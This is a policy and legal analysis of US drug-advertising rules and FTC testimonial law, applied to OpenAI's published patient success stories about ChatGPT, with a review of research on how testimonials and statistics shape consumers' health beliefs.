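The "adequate provision" option in the FDA's rule dates from 1969, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026). In 1997, companies learned how to use it, but a September 2025 fact sheet from the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, says that the FDA "established a loophole" that year.

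Former officials also dispute that the guidance was an oversight. Paul Kim, who worked at the FDA in the 1990s, told BioSpace that the agency expected someone to challenge a ban in court and win, leaving the agency "with nothing." The evidence better supports HHS's account of the guidance's effect. Latham & Watkins agrees that it made broadcast advertising commercially viable, and Worst Pills, Best Pills reports that annual spending on consumer drug advertising grew from about $1.3 billion in 1998 to $8 billion in 2024.

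In 2007 Congress required the major statement to be clear, conspicuous and neutral. The requirement took effect in March 2008, but the FDA did not propose standards until 2010 or finish them until November 2023, and companies had another year to comply. The FDA attributed much of the delay to emergencies, including Ebola and COVID-19. It based the standards partly on an experiment in which on-screen text improved viewers' understanding of risks. Meanwhile, annual spending on television drug advertisements rose from $2.87 billion in 2007 to $4.58 billion in 2020. OpenAI's health claims changed markedly within a year, so a chatbot rule that took 16 years to write would be of little use.

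Meanwhile, the FDA had almost stopped sending enforcement letters. HHS says the number fell from more than 130 a year in the late 1990s to three in 2023. It blames the regulators, and its fact sheet promised that the FDA was "no longer asleep at the wheel." Some of the decline could also reflect better compliance, since companies had decades to learn the rules, and the totals alone cannot show which explanation is right.

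### The 2025 crackdown

In a memorandum signed on September 9, 2025, President Trump told HHS to ensure that drug advertisements were transparent and accurate, "including by increasing the amount of information regarding any risks." He also told the FDA to enforce the existing advertising law. The administration announced the crackdown the same day.

The FDA then sent two kinds of letter. In one, a form notice, it told companies to remove any promotional material that broke the rules. HHS said this notice would go to every sponsor of an approved drug, several thousand companies, so a company could receive one without having done anything wrong.

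The other kind was a violation letter about a particular company's advertising. The FDA announced more than 100 of these in September, including warning letters and less serious "untitled" letters. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *FDA pushes for broader powers* that the FDA had issued "thousands of letters" telling companies to remove misleading advertisements. That is true only if the total includes the form notices.

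The most detailed count comes from the Video Advertising Bureau, a trade group for television companies, which found 296 letters about drug promotion in a little over a year (Rijo, 2026, *Pharma TV ad spend drops 4% in 2025 as digital gains 21%*). The published figures are hard to compare because they cover different periods and types of letter.

| Source | Period | Letters counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
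| HHS | Late 1990s | Enforcement letters per year | More than 130 |
| HHS | 2023 | Enforcement letters | 3 |
| Makary, in BioSpace | 2023 | Enforcement letters | 1 |
| Makary, in BioSpace | 2024 | Enforcement letters | 0 |
| Latham & Watkins | 2024 | Untitled letters | 5 |
| Latham & Watkins | 2025 to July 2026 | Untitled letters | More than 40 |
| Video Advertising Bureau, in Rijo | September 9, 2025, to September 30, 2026 | Letters about drug promotion | 296, including 212 warning letters |

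Makary's figures are lower than the others, possibly because he counted only warning letters. But all the counts show very few letters in 2023 and 2024, followed by a steep rise.

By the trade group's count, 201 of the 212 warning letters concerned drug brands' websites, although politicians mostly talked about television. Only 52 letters mentioned television advertisements, and 48 of those were untitled letters. The group has an obvious interest in making television advertising look compliant, but if its count is right, the FDA has sent most of its sternest letters about websites, which is also where OpenAI publishes its patient stories.

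HHS also listed "chatbot interactions" among the kinds of digital promotion it wanted the FDA to police. The phrase refers to companies using chatbots to promote drugs, so it would not bring advertisements for chatbots themselves under the rule.

By 2026, three lawyers had argued in Life Science Leader's *Beyond The Fine Print* that the untitled letters showed the FDA paying more attention to the net impression an advertisement leaves than to whether the company had technically disclosed each risk. Emotional stories, music, pacing and the order of scenes can affect that impression. The lawyers cite a February letter to the drugmaker Novo Nordisk as one of several in which the FDA objected to advertisements that emphasized good outcomes with too little context about risks. Other advertisements left out limits on who should take a drug, which made it seem suitable for more patients than the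 FDA had approved it for.

The legal standard is old, and it would be premature to call this a formal change of policy. In practice, though, adding a disclaimer may not be enough for fair balance, since a company could read out every required warning and still get a letter because a moving patient story had overwhelmed the warnings.

In its fiscal 2027 budget request, the FDA also asked Congress to treat a drug as misbranded if a consumer advertisement "lacks fair balance" and creates a misleading impression of the drug's benefits, its approved uses or its FDA approval. The agency's rule already makes a drug misbranded when its advertising lacks fair balance, but the phrase comes from the rule, not from section 502(n). The proposal would write it into the statute, where a later FDA could not remove it.

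### The proposal to end adequate provision

The crackdown has not yet changed the rule's text, but the FDA plans to delete the adequate-provision option. Television and radio advertisements would then have to contain the whole brief summary. According to Radio Ink's *FDA Moves Closer to Rule That Could Push Pharma Ads Off Radio*, the plan appeared on July 8, 2026, in the Unified Agenda, the federal government's list of pending rules.

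The agenda entry only announced what the FDA intended to do, but several organizations reported it as if the agency had already issued a proposal, including the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' group, in *FDA Announces Proposed Rule on Direct-to-Consumer Advertising*. The FDA aimed to publish the proposal by December 2026 and a final rule in mid-2027. As of early December it had not published the proposal, and the adequate-provision option remained in force. Further delay would be unsurprising. Regulatory Focus' *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* pointed out that agencies often miss their agenda dates, sometimes by years.

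HHS argues that drug advertising deceives patients, creates demand for drugs they do not need and wastes public money. It cites a study in which exposure to commercials for cholesterol-lowering statins raised low-risk patients' odds of a high-cholesterol diagnosis by 16 to 20% and of starting a statin by 16 to 22%. These figures suggest that advertising can increase treatment among people who have little to gain from it, but they don't show that a longer list of side effects would prevent this.

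Critics call the plan a disguised ban on drug advertising. Jason Cober, who spent 18 years in the FDA's drug-promotion office, said most companies could not fit a brief summary into even a 90-second commercial (Eglovitch, 2026, *Experts*). Mark Gardner, a lawyer who specializes in FDA matters, told BioSpace that advertisements would be ten minutes long. The FDA expects "a decrease or cessation of product advertising" (quoted in Zywicki, 2026, *FDA’s Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*). Zywicki suspects that this is the aim, because Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has called for an outright ban. Lawyers expect companies to challenge a final rule on free-speech grounds.

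A better objection is that viewers might not understand an exhaustive list of risks. *Coming Soon* (Levy and Wasserstein, 2026) quotes FDA advice from more than a decade ago that a brief summary for consumers should focus on the most important risks "rather than an exhaustive list." The agency was writing about print, where people can read at their own pace and reread difficult sentences. They can't easily do that with a commercial, so an exhaustive list would probably work even worse on television.

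The same advice also suggests how the FDA could avoid a ban. Latham & Watkins note that the agency has not said whether broadcasters would have to use the print version of the summary or a modified one. A short summary of the main risks might make commercials only somewhat longer, but if the FDA required everything in the labeling, the critics would be right about most drugs. It is also unclear how the change would apply online, where News/Media Alliance says advertisers use the same option.

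In July 2026, Public Citizen petitioned the FDA for an outright ban. It argues that better enforcement would not be enough, because misleading advertisements can run for months or years before the agency sends a warning, and stronger penalties often don't follow. It called the first year of the FDA's crackdown disappointing. It also cites two studies. In one, about 94% of prime-time drug commercials used positive emotional appeals in both 2004 and 2016. In the other, companies spent more on consumer advertising for drugs with less added clinical value.

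The last two findings seriously challenge fair balance, since a company could disclose every risk of a mediocre drug and still sell it with a touching story. Public Citizen is less convincing when it says there is no evidence that patients suffer in countries that ban these advertisements. That does not show that the advertisements do no good, and the drug industry's trade group, PhRMA, says they help patients make informed decisions and talk to their doctors. Public Citizen also cites the painkiller Vioxx, which doctors had prescribed to more than 80 million patients before its maker withdrew it in 2004 over heart risks. Vioxx was heavily advertised, but it is unclear from the total how many of those patients would have taken it without the advertising.

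Lucy Rose, who wrote FDA guidance on the subject in 1999, has suggested a smaller change. Companies would keep the existing warnings, partly for the roughly 10% of Americans without smartphones, and add a QR code that links to more safety information.

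## What the law requires of testimonials and health claims

Fair-balance rules cover only prescription drugs, so OpenAI's patient stories fall under general advertising law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices," and Section 12 prohibits false advertisements for food, drugs, devices, services and cosmetics. The FTC has applied these sections to testimonials through a policy statement, guides, staff guidance and, since 2024, a rule that carries fines.

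### When an advertisement is deceptive

The FTC (1983) explained its test in a policy statement addressed to Congress. An advertisement is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It makes a representation, or omits information, in a way that is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The representation or omission is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

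The FTC holds a company responsible for a false message that a significant minority of reasonable consumers take from its advertisement, even if most readers understand the advertisement correctly. In past cases, 10% to 22% of consumers was enough, according to the FTC staff's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* (December 2022). The consumers' interpretation must be reasonable, so a company isn't responsible for the few people who, in the FTC's example, think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The FTC does not need to show that anyone was deceived or that the company meant to mislead.

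If a company aims an advertisement at seriously ill people, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. The FTC also presumes that claims about health and safety are material, so materiality is rarely difficult to establish in such cases.

It is often harder to determine what an advertisement claims. The FTC looks at the whole advertisement, including the product's name, images and sentence order. Listerine's label said the mouthwash killed germs "by millions on contact" immediately before mentioning colds and sore throats. The FTC concluded that the label presented Listerine as a cold remedy, though neither phrase said so. When an implied claim is less obvious, the agency needs outside evidence, such as a copy test, in which researchers show people the advertisement and ask what it told them. Accurate text further down may not correct a misleading headline,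 since many people read only the headline.

### What counts as proof

Before making a health claim, an advertiser must have "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for it. FTC staff define this as tests or studies that experts in the relevant condition have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The evidence must also show that the claim is true in light of all the relevant research, so a company can't rely on one favorable study and ignore two better ones that found no effect.

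Staff generally expect randomized controlled trials. In these trials, researchers assign people at random to use the product or not, conceal who is in which group as far as they can, and look for a difference that is statistically significant and large enough to matter to patients. Staff will accept high-quality observational studies only if experts in the field consider them an acceptable substitute and a trial isn't feasible. Staff give the example of a supplement for preserving eyesight into old age, which would take at least ten years to test.

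Customers' experiences never count as proof of a medical claim, however sincere or numerous, because people may have improved for other reasons. Publishing a hundred stories like Bannon's would therefore not help OpenAI substantiate one.

Some industry lawyers think the staff went too far. *Misguided*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, argues that the 2022 guidance abandons a flexible standard and makes trials the only acceptable evidence. But *FTC Revises Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2023), by the law firm Cooley, says the basic legal framework has not materially changed since the previous edition in 1998. The staff do now put much more emphasis on trials, but they make an exception for observational studies, and they still weigh the cost of research and the harm a false claim could do. Their guidance has no legal force. Courts have often required trials for health claims, but in 2015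 a federal appeals court rejected an FTC order that would have required one company to run two trials.

The right evidence for a chatbot health claim depends on the claim. "ChatGPT names the right illness" is a claim about accuracy, which researchers can test by comparing the chatbot's suggestions with confirmed diagnoses. "ChatGPT saves lives" is a claim about patient outcomes, and the obvious test would be a clinical trial. The FTC defers heavily to what experts in a field accept, so it might not insist on a trial for the accuracy claim.

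### The Endorsement Guides

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), usually called the Endorsement Guides, apply these principles to testimonials. An endorsement is any promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the views or experience of someone other than the advertiser. If a dog owner buys a new brand of food and praises it online, the review is not an endorsement in this sense, but it becomes one if the manufacturer features it on its home page.

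Even when a customer is honest, the advertiser must be able to prove what the testimonial implies, just as if the advertiser had made the claim itself. If a web page for a baldness treatment consists entirely of testimonials from delighted customers, the company needs scientific evidence that the treatment grows hair.

A testimonial about a key feature of a product usually implies that other buyers can expect similar results. Suppose three homeowners say that a heat pump cut their monthly bills by $100, $125 and $150, but fewer than 20% of buyers save at least $100. The company must then clearly disclose what buyers generally save, for example that "the average homeowner saves $35 per month."

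The FTC has anticipated several ways of making such a figure look better than it is. An advertiser can't use an average inflated by a few exceptional customers, or a range too wide to be useful. It also can't count only the customers who kept using the product. If members who stay on a diet program for six months typically lose 35 pounds, but only a fifth of those who join stay that long, the company must disclose what people who join can expect.

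Before 2009, advertisers could publish an exceptional result as long as they clearly told readers not to expect the same, and "results not typical" became a standard phrase. The FTC tested that phrase and a longer, blunter version, and found that neither did enough to stop people from treating the featured results as representative. Advertisers' groups opposed revising the *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising*, and the Direct Marketing Association wanted to keep the existing approach "until there is a demonstrated market failure across all media channels." The FTC revised the guides anyway, so a disclaimer is no longer enough by itself, but an advertiser can still use one if it has reliable tests showing that its own advertisement doesn't mislead people.

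The advertiser must also disclose any material connection to an endorser that a significant minority of the audience wouldn't expect. The FTC says these connections include family and personal relationships, payment, free products and early access. The disclosure doesn't have to give every detail, but it must be hard to miss. Online, it must also be unavoidable, so a disclosure that readers see only after clicking a link doesn't meet the standard.

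### Guides, and a rule with penalties

The Endorsement Guides are the FTC's interpretation of Section 5. A company doesn't break the law just by departing from them, and the FTC would still have to prove that the advertisement was deceptive. If it succeeds, it can get an order to stop the claim and sometimes refunds or civil penalties.

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) is binding law and took effect in October 2024. Courts can fine companies for knowing violations. The maximum fine was $53,088 per violation when the FTC sent its *Warning Letter* (2025) to companies it suspected of breaking the rule.

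Most of the rule concerns fake and manipulated reviews, but two provisions cover testimonials. A company may not publish a testimonial if it knows, or should know, that the person doesn't exist, never used the product or had a materially different experience. It also may not publish a testimonial from one of its own officers, managers, employees or agents without clearly disclosing the relationship, unless the audience already knows about it. FTC staff say a company is responsible for testimonials on its own website because it is publishing them as promotion, not just hosting reviews.

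The rule does not require testimonials to reflect typical results. A company risks a fine for each violation if it invents a patient, but it faces an ordinary deception case if it presents a real but extremely unusual patient as typical.

### The Bannon article

OpenAI's article about Lauren Bannon is almost certainly an endorsement, because it presents her experience under her own name and OpenAI published it. It also seems to be advertising, since it is about the benefits of one named product and the seller of that product published it. The FTC's staff count press releases, interviews and other online content as advertising when companies use them to promote a product. OpenAI could still argue that the page is educational, since it appears on a site of lessons and is labeled "Article." That might matter because the FTC has authority only over commercial speech, as the FTC (2016) acknowledged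 in a policy on advertisements that resemble other content.

What the article implies is much less certain. There are at least three plausible readings, and each would require different evidence.

| What a reader might conclude | Support in the article | Evidence OpenAI would need |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT helped one woman ask for a test | The account of how she pressed her doctor; the remark that ChatGPT "empowered" her to advocate for herself | Her medical records and her conversations with ChatGPT |
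| ChatGPT can identify illnesses that doctors have missed | The headline, "When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT"; its suggestion of Hashimoto's | Studies comparing its suggestions with later diagnoses in patients whose doctors were stuck |
| ChatGPT finds missed cancers and saves lives | The summary, which says she used it to "uncover thyroid cancer"; her statement that it saved her life | Trials showing that patients who use it have cancers found earlier or live longer |

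OpenAI's best argument is that the body of the article credits the scan and biopsy with finding the cancer, so a careful reader would conclude only that ChatGPT started a useful chain of events.

However, the FTC wouldn't have to show that most people take away the broadest message. It could argue that the likely audience includes people with unexplained symptoms, who may be especially ready to believe that ChatGPT will succeed where their doctors failed. The middle reading seems the easiest to prove, because it follows from the headline and the plot. The claim about cancer is harder to prove, since ChatGPT never suggested cancer, although OpenAI's summary encourages that reading. A copy test could settle which messages people take away.

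OpenAI's published evidence doesn't support either broader reading. In the company's June comparison, physicians preferred its model's written answers to those of other physicians. The FTC staff describe a similar mismatch in an advertisement for brain-training software. The advertiser claims that the software improves memory and shows a man looking for his keys, but its study tested only short-term mental tasks and so doesn't support the claim. OpenAI would likewise need to test people like Bannon, and to test them with its current product, because it has released several new models since she fell ill in 2024.

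The typicality problem is just as difficult. OpenAI could argue that finding missed illnesses isn't a "key attribute" of ChatGPT because most people use it for other things, but it is the only attribute this article promotes, apart from a passing mention of Bannon's marketing work. If the FTC rejected the argument, OpenAI would have to disclose what users in her position can generally expect. The disclosure might read: "Of every 100 people who ask ChatGPT about symptoms their doctors can't explain, about 3 later receive a diagnosis it suggested."

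The 3 is invented, and OpenAI probably doesn't know the real number, because it rarely learns what happens after a conversation ends. It couldn't base the figure only on people who, like Bannon, insisted on a test, just as the diet company can't count only the members who stayed. Device law also discourages OpenAI from publishing such a figure.

A disclaimer wouldn't be a reliable substitute. The FTC staff give the example of an app whose promise to treat acne with flashing lights is immediately followed, in type of the same size, by a statement that it is "not intended for the treatment of any disease." The staff consider the disclaimer ineffective because it contradicts the claim. OpenAI's claim is implied rather than express, so "not intended for diagnosis" might clarify it for some readers, but it would be odd in a story about how ChatGPT helped a woman get diagnosed.

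OpenAI's easiest solution would be to narrow the claim. It could replace "uncover thyroid cancer" with a sentence saying that ChatGPT suggested a thyroid test and doctors later found cancer. It could also cut or qualify the line about saving her life. OpenAI is responsible for what the quotation implies, even though Bannon sincerely believes it.

OpenAI mentions no payment, free subscription or personal tie to Bannon. If there was none, it has no connection to disclose. The fake-reviews rule probably doesn't apply, because nothing suggests that OpenAI invented Bannon or misrepresented what happened to her.

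### The employee's wife and other insiders

The cancer patient who spoke at the GPT-5 launch was also giving an endorsement, since OpenAI put her on stage. Part of her account is easy to support, because OpenAI would only need evidence that ChatGPT can explain a biopsy report in language patients understand. But she also said ChatGPT helped her decide about radiation. If viewers concluded that it helps patients make better treatment decisions, OpenAI would need evidence that it does, and of how often.

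Her marriage to an OpenAI employee is a material connection if viewers would have given her account less weight had they known about it, as many probably would have. *Release of GPT-5* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, lists her husband, Felipe Millon, among the presenters. If viewers learned at the event that he worked for OpenAI and was married to her, OpenAI probably didn't need to say more. A disclosure can be short. FTC staff say that someone giving a testimonial can simply call the product "my wife's company's." If OpenAI later posted a clip of her speaking alone, the clip would need its own disclosure.

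Even if OpenAI failed to disclose the marriage, it would not have broken the fake-reviews rule. The rule mentions spouses and other close relatives only in connection with consumer reviews. For testimonials, it covers officers, managers, employees and agents.

Ayrin Santoso's story is therefore legally riskier for OpenAI. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* doesn't mention that Santoso works for the company. If Santoso was already an employee when the report came out, the omission could fall under the rule, and a mention on a different page wouldn't fix it. OpenAI's strongest defense would be that the report is a policy document rather than an advertisement. That argument is stronger here than for the Bannon article because much of the report is about regulation. Kate Rouch's story doesn't have this problem, since her audience knew her job.

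The FTC gives the example of an advertisement about a dieter who lost 110 pounds by drinking a company's shakes, eating only raw vegetables and exercising for six hours a day. Readers who learn all this are unlikely to expect the same result, so the advertisement probably doesn't imply that it is typical. Sid Sijbrandij's team of experts and monthly tumor data are similarly extraordinary, and OpenAI describes them at length. But the shake company must still show that its shakes contributed to the weight loss, and OpenAI would likewise need evidence that ChatGPT contributed to Sijbrandij's recovery.

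### How this differs from fair balance

The FTC's deception test depends on whether an advertisement would mislead people without the disclosure, whereas fair balance applies whether or not it would.

Blake, the early user, said ChatGPT had arranged scattered medical records into a timeline. If that account is true and typical, OpenAI can publish it without mentioning that ChatGPT makes mistakes. A rule modeled on fair balance would require OpenAI to add the main risks and make them about as prominent as the praise. The typicality requirement covers only the benefit, so OpenAI could disclose how often ChatGPT suggests the right diagnosis and still omit how often it frightens healthy people into having tests.

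The FTC stated the principle in 1983: "Not all omissions are deceptive, even if providing the information would benefit consumers." But an omission can be deceptive even in an advertisement that never mentions safety. For example, the FTC's staff say that an energy drink's maker should disclose that one of the drink's ingredients can significantly raise blood pressure when people consume it daily. The FTC could make a similar argument about a chatbot that sometimes tells people with an emergency to stay home. OpenAI could reply that most people already know chatbots make mistakes, and the FTC does consider how familiar the public is with a product and whether the information is available elsewhere. If the FTC won, OpenAI would have to disclose the danger of such advice clearly, but it still wouldn't have to give a full account of ChatGPT's risks.

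The FTC can also require disclosures by rule when an omission is unfair rather than deceptive. It did this for home insulation because buyers had no standard way to compare products. Companies must test insulation by a set method and include the result in their advertising. The FTC has made no comparable rule for chatbots.

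## What testimonials do to consumers' beliefs

Whether OpenAI's article about Lauren Bannon is deceptive depends largely on what readers conclude from it. Researchers have measured what people conclude from testimonials for supplements, diet programs and drugs. Manoj Hastak and Michael Mazis submitted two of the most relevant studies to the FTC before it revised its Endorsement Guides.

### Testimonials and typical results

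For *The Effect of Consumer Testimonials and Disclosures on Ad Communication*, Hastak and Mazis (2003) interviewed 200 people in seven shopping malls. All of them took dietary supplements and had breathing problems, low energy or chronic pain, and 80% were at least 60 years old. One group read only a letter that praised a supplement without naming any illness. The other five groups also read a booklet of 18 testimonials from people who said the supplement had helped with conditions such as asthma and arthritis.

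Of the people who read the booklet with no disclosure, 71% took it to mean that the supplement would ease breathing problems for at least half of those who tried it, and 79% thought it meant the same for pain. Of those who saw only the letter, 12% drew each conclusion. Most of the effect therefore came from the testimonials rather than from a general faith in supplements.

Four of the groups saw a boxed notice in bold type at the bottom of every page. The mildest said the testimonials did not imply that readers would have similar results, and the bluntest said they "do not prove our product works." None of the four notices significantly reduced the share of people who thought the supplement worked for at least half of users. The longest notice resembled the disclaimers that AI companies use, since it said the company made no medical claims and did not intend the testimonials as a diagnosis.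 Among people who saw it, 76% still took away the message about breathing and 82% the message about pain.

With only about 34 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a drop of less than 20 percentage points. But several of the shares rose, so it probably didn't miss a large benefit. Many people also seem to have ignored the notices. Only one of the 132 people who had seen a notice mentioned it when interviewers asked what the booklet had said. When asked directly about a notice, between 27% and 48% of each group could say roughly what it meant.

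In a second, much larger study, *Effects of Consumer Testimonials*, Hastak and Mazis (2004) showed 1,624 shoppers a one-page print advertisement for a fictional weight-loss program, cholesterol supplement or vending-machine business. They chose people who might buy the product, such as recent dieters for the weight-loss program. Interviewers took the page away before asking what it had suggested.

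In one version of the weight-loss advertisement, five customers said they had lost between 48 and 72 pounds. Some shoppers saw it with no disclosure, and others saw one of three disclosures in bold red type. The results for this version were:

| Disclosure | Said the ad suggested new users would lose at least 48 pounds | Said it suggested at least half of new users would | Personally expected an average loss of at least 20 pounds |
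|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 36% | 87% |
| "Results not typical" | 55% | 28% | 83% |
| Based on a few people; you are not likely to have similar results | 48% | 23% | 81% |
| The average user loses about 10 pounds in three months | 15% | 3% | 42% |

The two vague disclosures significantly reduced the first figure but left it at around half. In a version where customers claimed to have lost 24 to 36 pounds, 58% of people who saw no disclosure thought new users could expect to lose at least 24 pounds, compared with 75% and 76% of those who saw the vague disclosures. With about 65 people per group, the increase may be partly due to chance, but the vague disclosures clearly didn't correct the impression the testimonials gave.

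Giving the average worked much better, but 42% of the people who had just read that users lose about 10 pounds still expected an average loss of at least twice that. Fifteen percent still took away the 48-pound message, a share within the range that the FTC has treated as a significant minority. Some of that 15% may have been guessing, since 5% of people gave similar answers after reading testimonials with no numbers.

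People also didn't believe everything they thought the advertisement said. Without a disclosure, 60% thought it suggested that new users would lose at least 50 pounds, but only 19% believed the average loss would be that large. The FTC's test starts with what people think an advertisement says, but the harm to patients depends more on what they believe.

Some versions of the cholesterol and vending advertisements had only one testimonial, as the Bannon article does. When a single customer reported a 60-point drop in cholesterol, 58% of readers said the advertisement suggested that new users could expect the same drop, and 33% said it suggested that at least half of new users would get it. When the company made the claim itself, the figures were 86% and 65%. Readers therefore took less from one testimonial than from a direct claim, but a third still took the result as typical. Adding "results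 not typical" made no significant difference.

Consumers sometimes find a customer more convincing than the company. After reading one owner's account of earning $2,400 a month from vending machines, 29% of people personally expected new owners to earn at least that much, compared with 12% when the company made the claim. For a claim about cholesterol, more people believed the company's figure (38%) than the customer's (22%).

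OpenAI's stories present ChatGPT as having helped someone or, in the boldest cases, saved their life, with no measure of benefit comparable to pounds lost. The supplement booklet is therefore the closer comparison, because the researchers asked its readers whether the product worked and for how many people, rather than how large the benefit was. The booklet had 18 testimonials, more than OpenAI's dozen or so and far more than a reader of the Bannon article alone would see.

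### Testimonials on drug websites

Testimonials had much less effect in a later experiment by researchers from the FDA and RTI International, a research institute. Sullivan, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Testimonials and Informational Videos on Branded Prescription Drug Websites*, recruited 1,070 people with acid reflux and 1,055 with high blood pressure. Each visited a website for a fictional drug that treated their condition. Every version described the drug's benefits and risks in text. Some also had a video, which showed either an actor playing a satisfied patient or an animation of how the drug worked.

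The testimonial did not make the drug seem more effective. People with acid reflux who watched it estimated that 70 of every 100 patients would benefit, compared with 75 among those who saw no video. For high blood pressure, the estimates were 63 and 64. The researchers also asked how likely people were to discuss the drug with a doctor or request it, on a scale from 1 to 5. For acid reflux, the average was 2.8 with or without the testimonial. For high blood pressure, it was 2.4 with the testimonial and 2.1 without it. None of these differences was statistically significant.

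The testimonial seemed to distract people from the written risks. Among people with acid reflux, 90% of those who saw no video recognized a warning for nursing women, compared with 74% of those who saw the testimonial. Among people with high blood pressure, 74% of those who saw no video recognized a warning about angioedema, a dangerous swelling under the skin, compared with 51% of those who saw the testimonial. The animation also reduced recognition of the nursing warning, so at least part of the effect may come from video in general rather than from patients' stories.

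These null results seriously challenge the claim that testimonials always mislead. The samples were large, and the researchers had predicted that videos would make the drugs seem more effective. The acid-reflux group even trusted the website slightly less when it included a testimonial.

The two sets of findings are compatible because the comparison groups differed. Hastak and Mazis compared their booklet with a letter that made no specific health claims. Sullivan and colleagues compared a website that had a testimonial with one that already explained the drug's benefits. A testimonial may change people's beliefs a great deal when they have little other information, and hardly at all when the page already makes the same claim. The Bannon article gives readers no other evidence of how well ChatGPT identifies illnesses, so it is closer to the booklet.

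### Stories against statistics

If OpenAI published ChatGPT's success rate next to Bannon's story, readers would have better evidence than the story, but they might not rely on it.

Peter Ubel, a physician who studies medical decisions, tested a similar situation in experiments summarized in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients. Participants imagined that they had angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. They read that bypass surgery helped 75% of patients and that balloon angioplasty, a less invasive procedure, helped 50%, and then chose between the two. When participants saw only these statistics, 58% chose surgery. When they also read patients' stories, a little over a third did.

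In that experiment, surgery was unpopular whether three-quarters of its stories were successes, matching the statistics, or only half were, with no significant difference between the two. The mix did matter in an earlier experiment, where 44% chose surgery after reading the matching set and 30% after reading the other. Stories may have made people think about what open-heart surgery is like, which is sensible to consider and which a cure rate leaves out, so 58% was not necessarily the correct share and the stories did not necessarily mislead people.

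A follow-up study found that whether people use statistics depends partly on how the statistics are presented. Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005), in *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions*, again varied whether the stories matched the cure rates. When the rates were given in ordinary sentences, 41% chose surgery after reading representative stories and 20% after reading unrepresentative ones. The gap disappeared when the researchers added a short quiz and a pictograph, which is a picture showing how many patients a treatment helps. In a second test, the quiz had no effect by itself, but the pictograph raised the share choosing surgery from 27% to 40%.

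Researchers have long disagreed about whether stories or statistics are more persuasive in general. According to *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence*, some reviews favored stories, while experimental work and a meta-analysis favored statistics. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, tried to resolve the conflict by combining the results of 61 papers. They found that stories were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, as when the subject was their own health or a severe threat. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, the subject was not health or the issue affected someone else. Booth's *UTA study* (2020), a university press release, summarized the finding by saying that people rely on anecdotes more when they feel anxious and vulnerable.

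Freling's team would expect a reader with unexplained symptoms to be swayed more by a story like "When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT" than by statistics. But the effect may not be large. *Vaccine communication*, a review of research on vaccine messages, cites another meta-analysis in which health stories had a small effect overall. Audio and video stories changed attitudes and behavior, but printed ones had no significant effect. If that applies here, the cancer patient who spoke at the GPT-5 launch would have influenced people more than the written article about Bannon.

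Averages are also an unreliable guide to what a single message will do. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* re-analyzed many meta-analyses that compared two versions of a persuasive message. It concluded that the choice of version usually matters little, and that advertisers can't count on an effect even under the conditions in which researchers expect one. The meta-analysis by Freling and colleagues is therefore a reason to test health testimonials on worried people, but it can't predict the effect of one web page.

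The closest test of a single story beside a statistic is *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* (Line, Jaramillo and colleagues, 2024). In the first experiment, 431 people considered vitamin B-12 injections for chronic headaches. One group read that the injections had worked for 87.3% of 1,000 patients in a fictional trial. Another read only about Jamie, a patient who joined a trial on her doctor's recommendation and felt better. A third group read both.

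All three groups ended up with similar views of the injections. One success story was about as persuasive as a trial of 1,000 people, but it added nothing for people who already knew the trial's result. This fits the null result for the drug websites. Readers had some reason to find the story persuasive, because they knew that Jamie was in a trial and could guess that other patients had improved too.

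A fourth group read the trial's result and then learned that the injections had not helped Jamie. These people thought the treatment less effective and were less willing to try it, even though the 87.3% already accounted for patients like her. In a later experiment with 1,539 people, a negative story again lowered opinions of the injections. Showing some participants the success rate as a picture raised their confidence in the treatment but did not weaken the story's effect. Adding a success story didn't reliably cancel the negative story's effect either.

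This makes OpenAI's choice to publish only successes more important. One account of ChatGPT misleading a patient might temper readers' expectations more than a success rate would.

### Why stories might outweigh rates

One proposed explanation is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) provides good evidence for the memory part of this explanation. Participants learned either how many of a sample of a product's reviews were positive or what one reviewer had experienced, such as stale sushi and a rude waiter. They then guessed whether a randomly chosen review of the product would be positive, and guessed again a day later.

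After a day, the effect of the statistic on people's guesses had faded by 73%, but the effect of the story had faded by only 32%. In their 2022 working paper, the researchers reported that people failed to recall the relevant information in 73% of cases for statistics and 39% for stories. People often read about a health product long before they need it, so a reader who sees both Bannon's story and an error rate might remember only the story when she falls ill months later. The experiment used product reviews and lasted only a day, however, so its results may not apply to health claims over longer periods.

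A related explanation is that people can't fully undo what a story has made them imagine. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked 1,500 people to judge fictional companies after seeing one analyst's recommendation, sometimes with a story that supported it. They then told participants that some recommendations were about a different company and therefore irrelevant. These irrelevant recommendations still moved people's estimates by about 1 point out of 100 without a story and by 4.2 points with one.

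The effect was small, but the stories should have had no effect at all. It disappeared when the stories were neutral, and about a third of it came from people who said the story had not influenced them. An advertiser therefore couldn't prove its testimonial harmless just by asking readers whether it had affected them.

Readers may also identify with the narrator. *Do personal stories make patient decision aids more effective?*, a review of earlier studies, found that people who read a patient's story in a written decision aid were more likely to make the same choice as that patient. *Vaccine communication* describes an experiment in which first-person stories about HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, made people feel more at risk than third-person stories did. Bannon and the other patients OpenAI quotes tell part of their stories in their own words.

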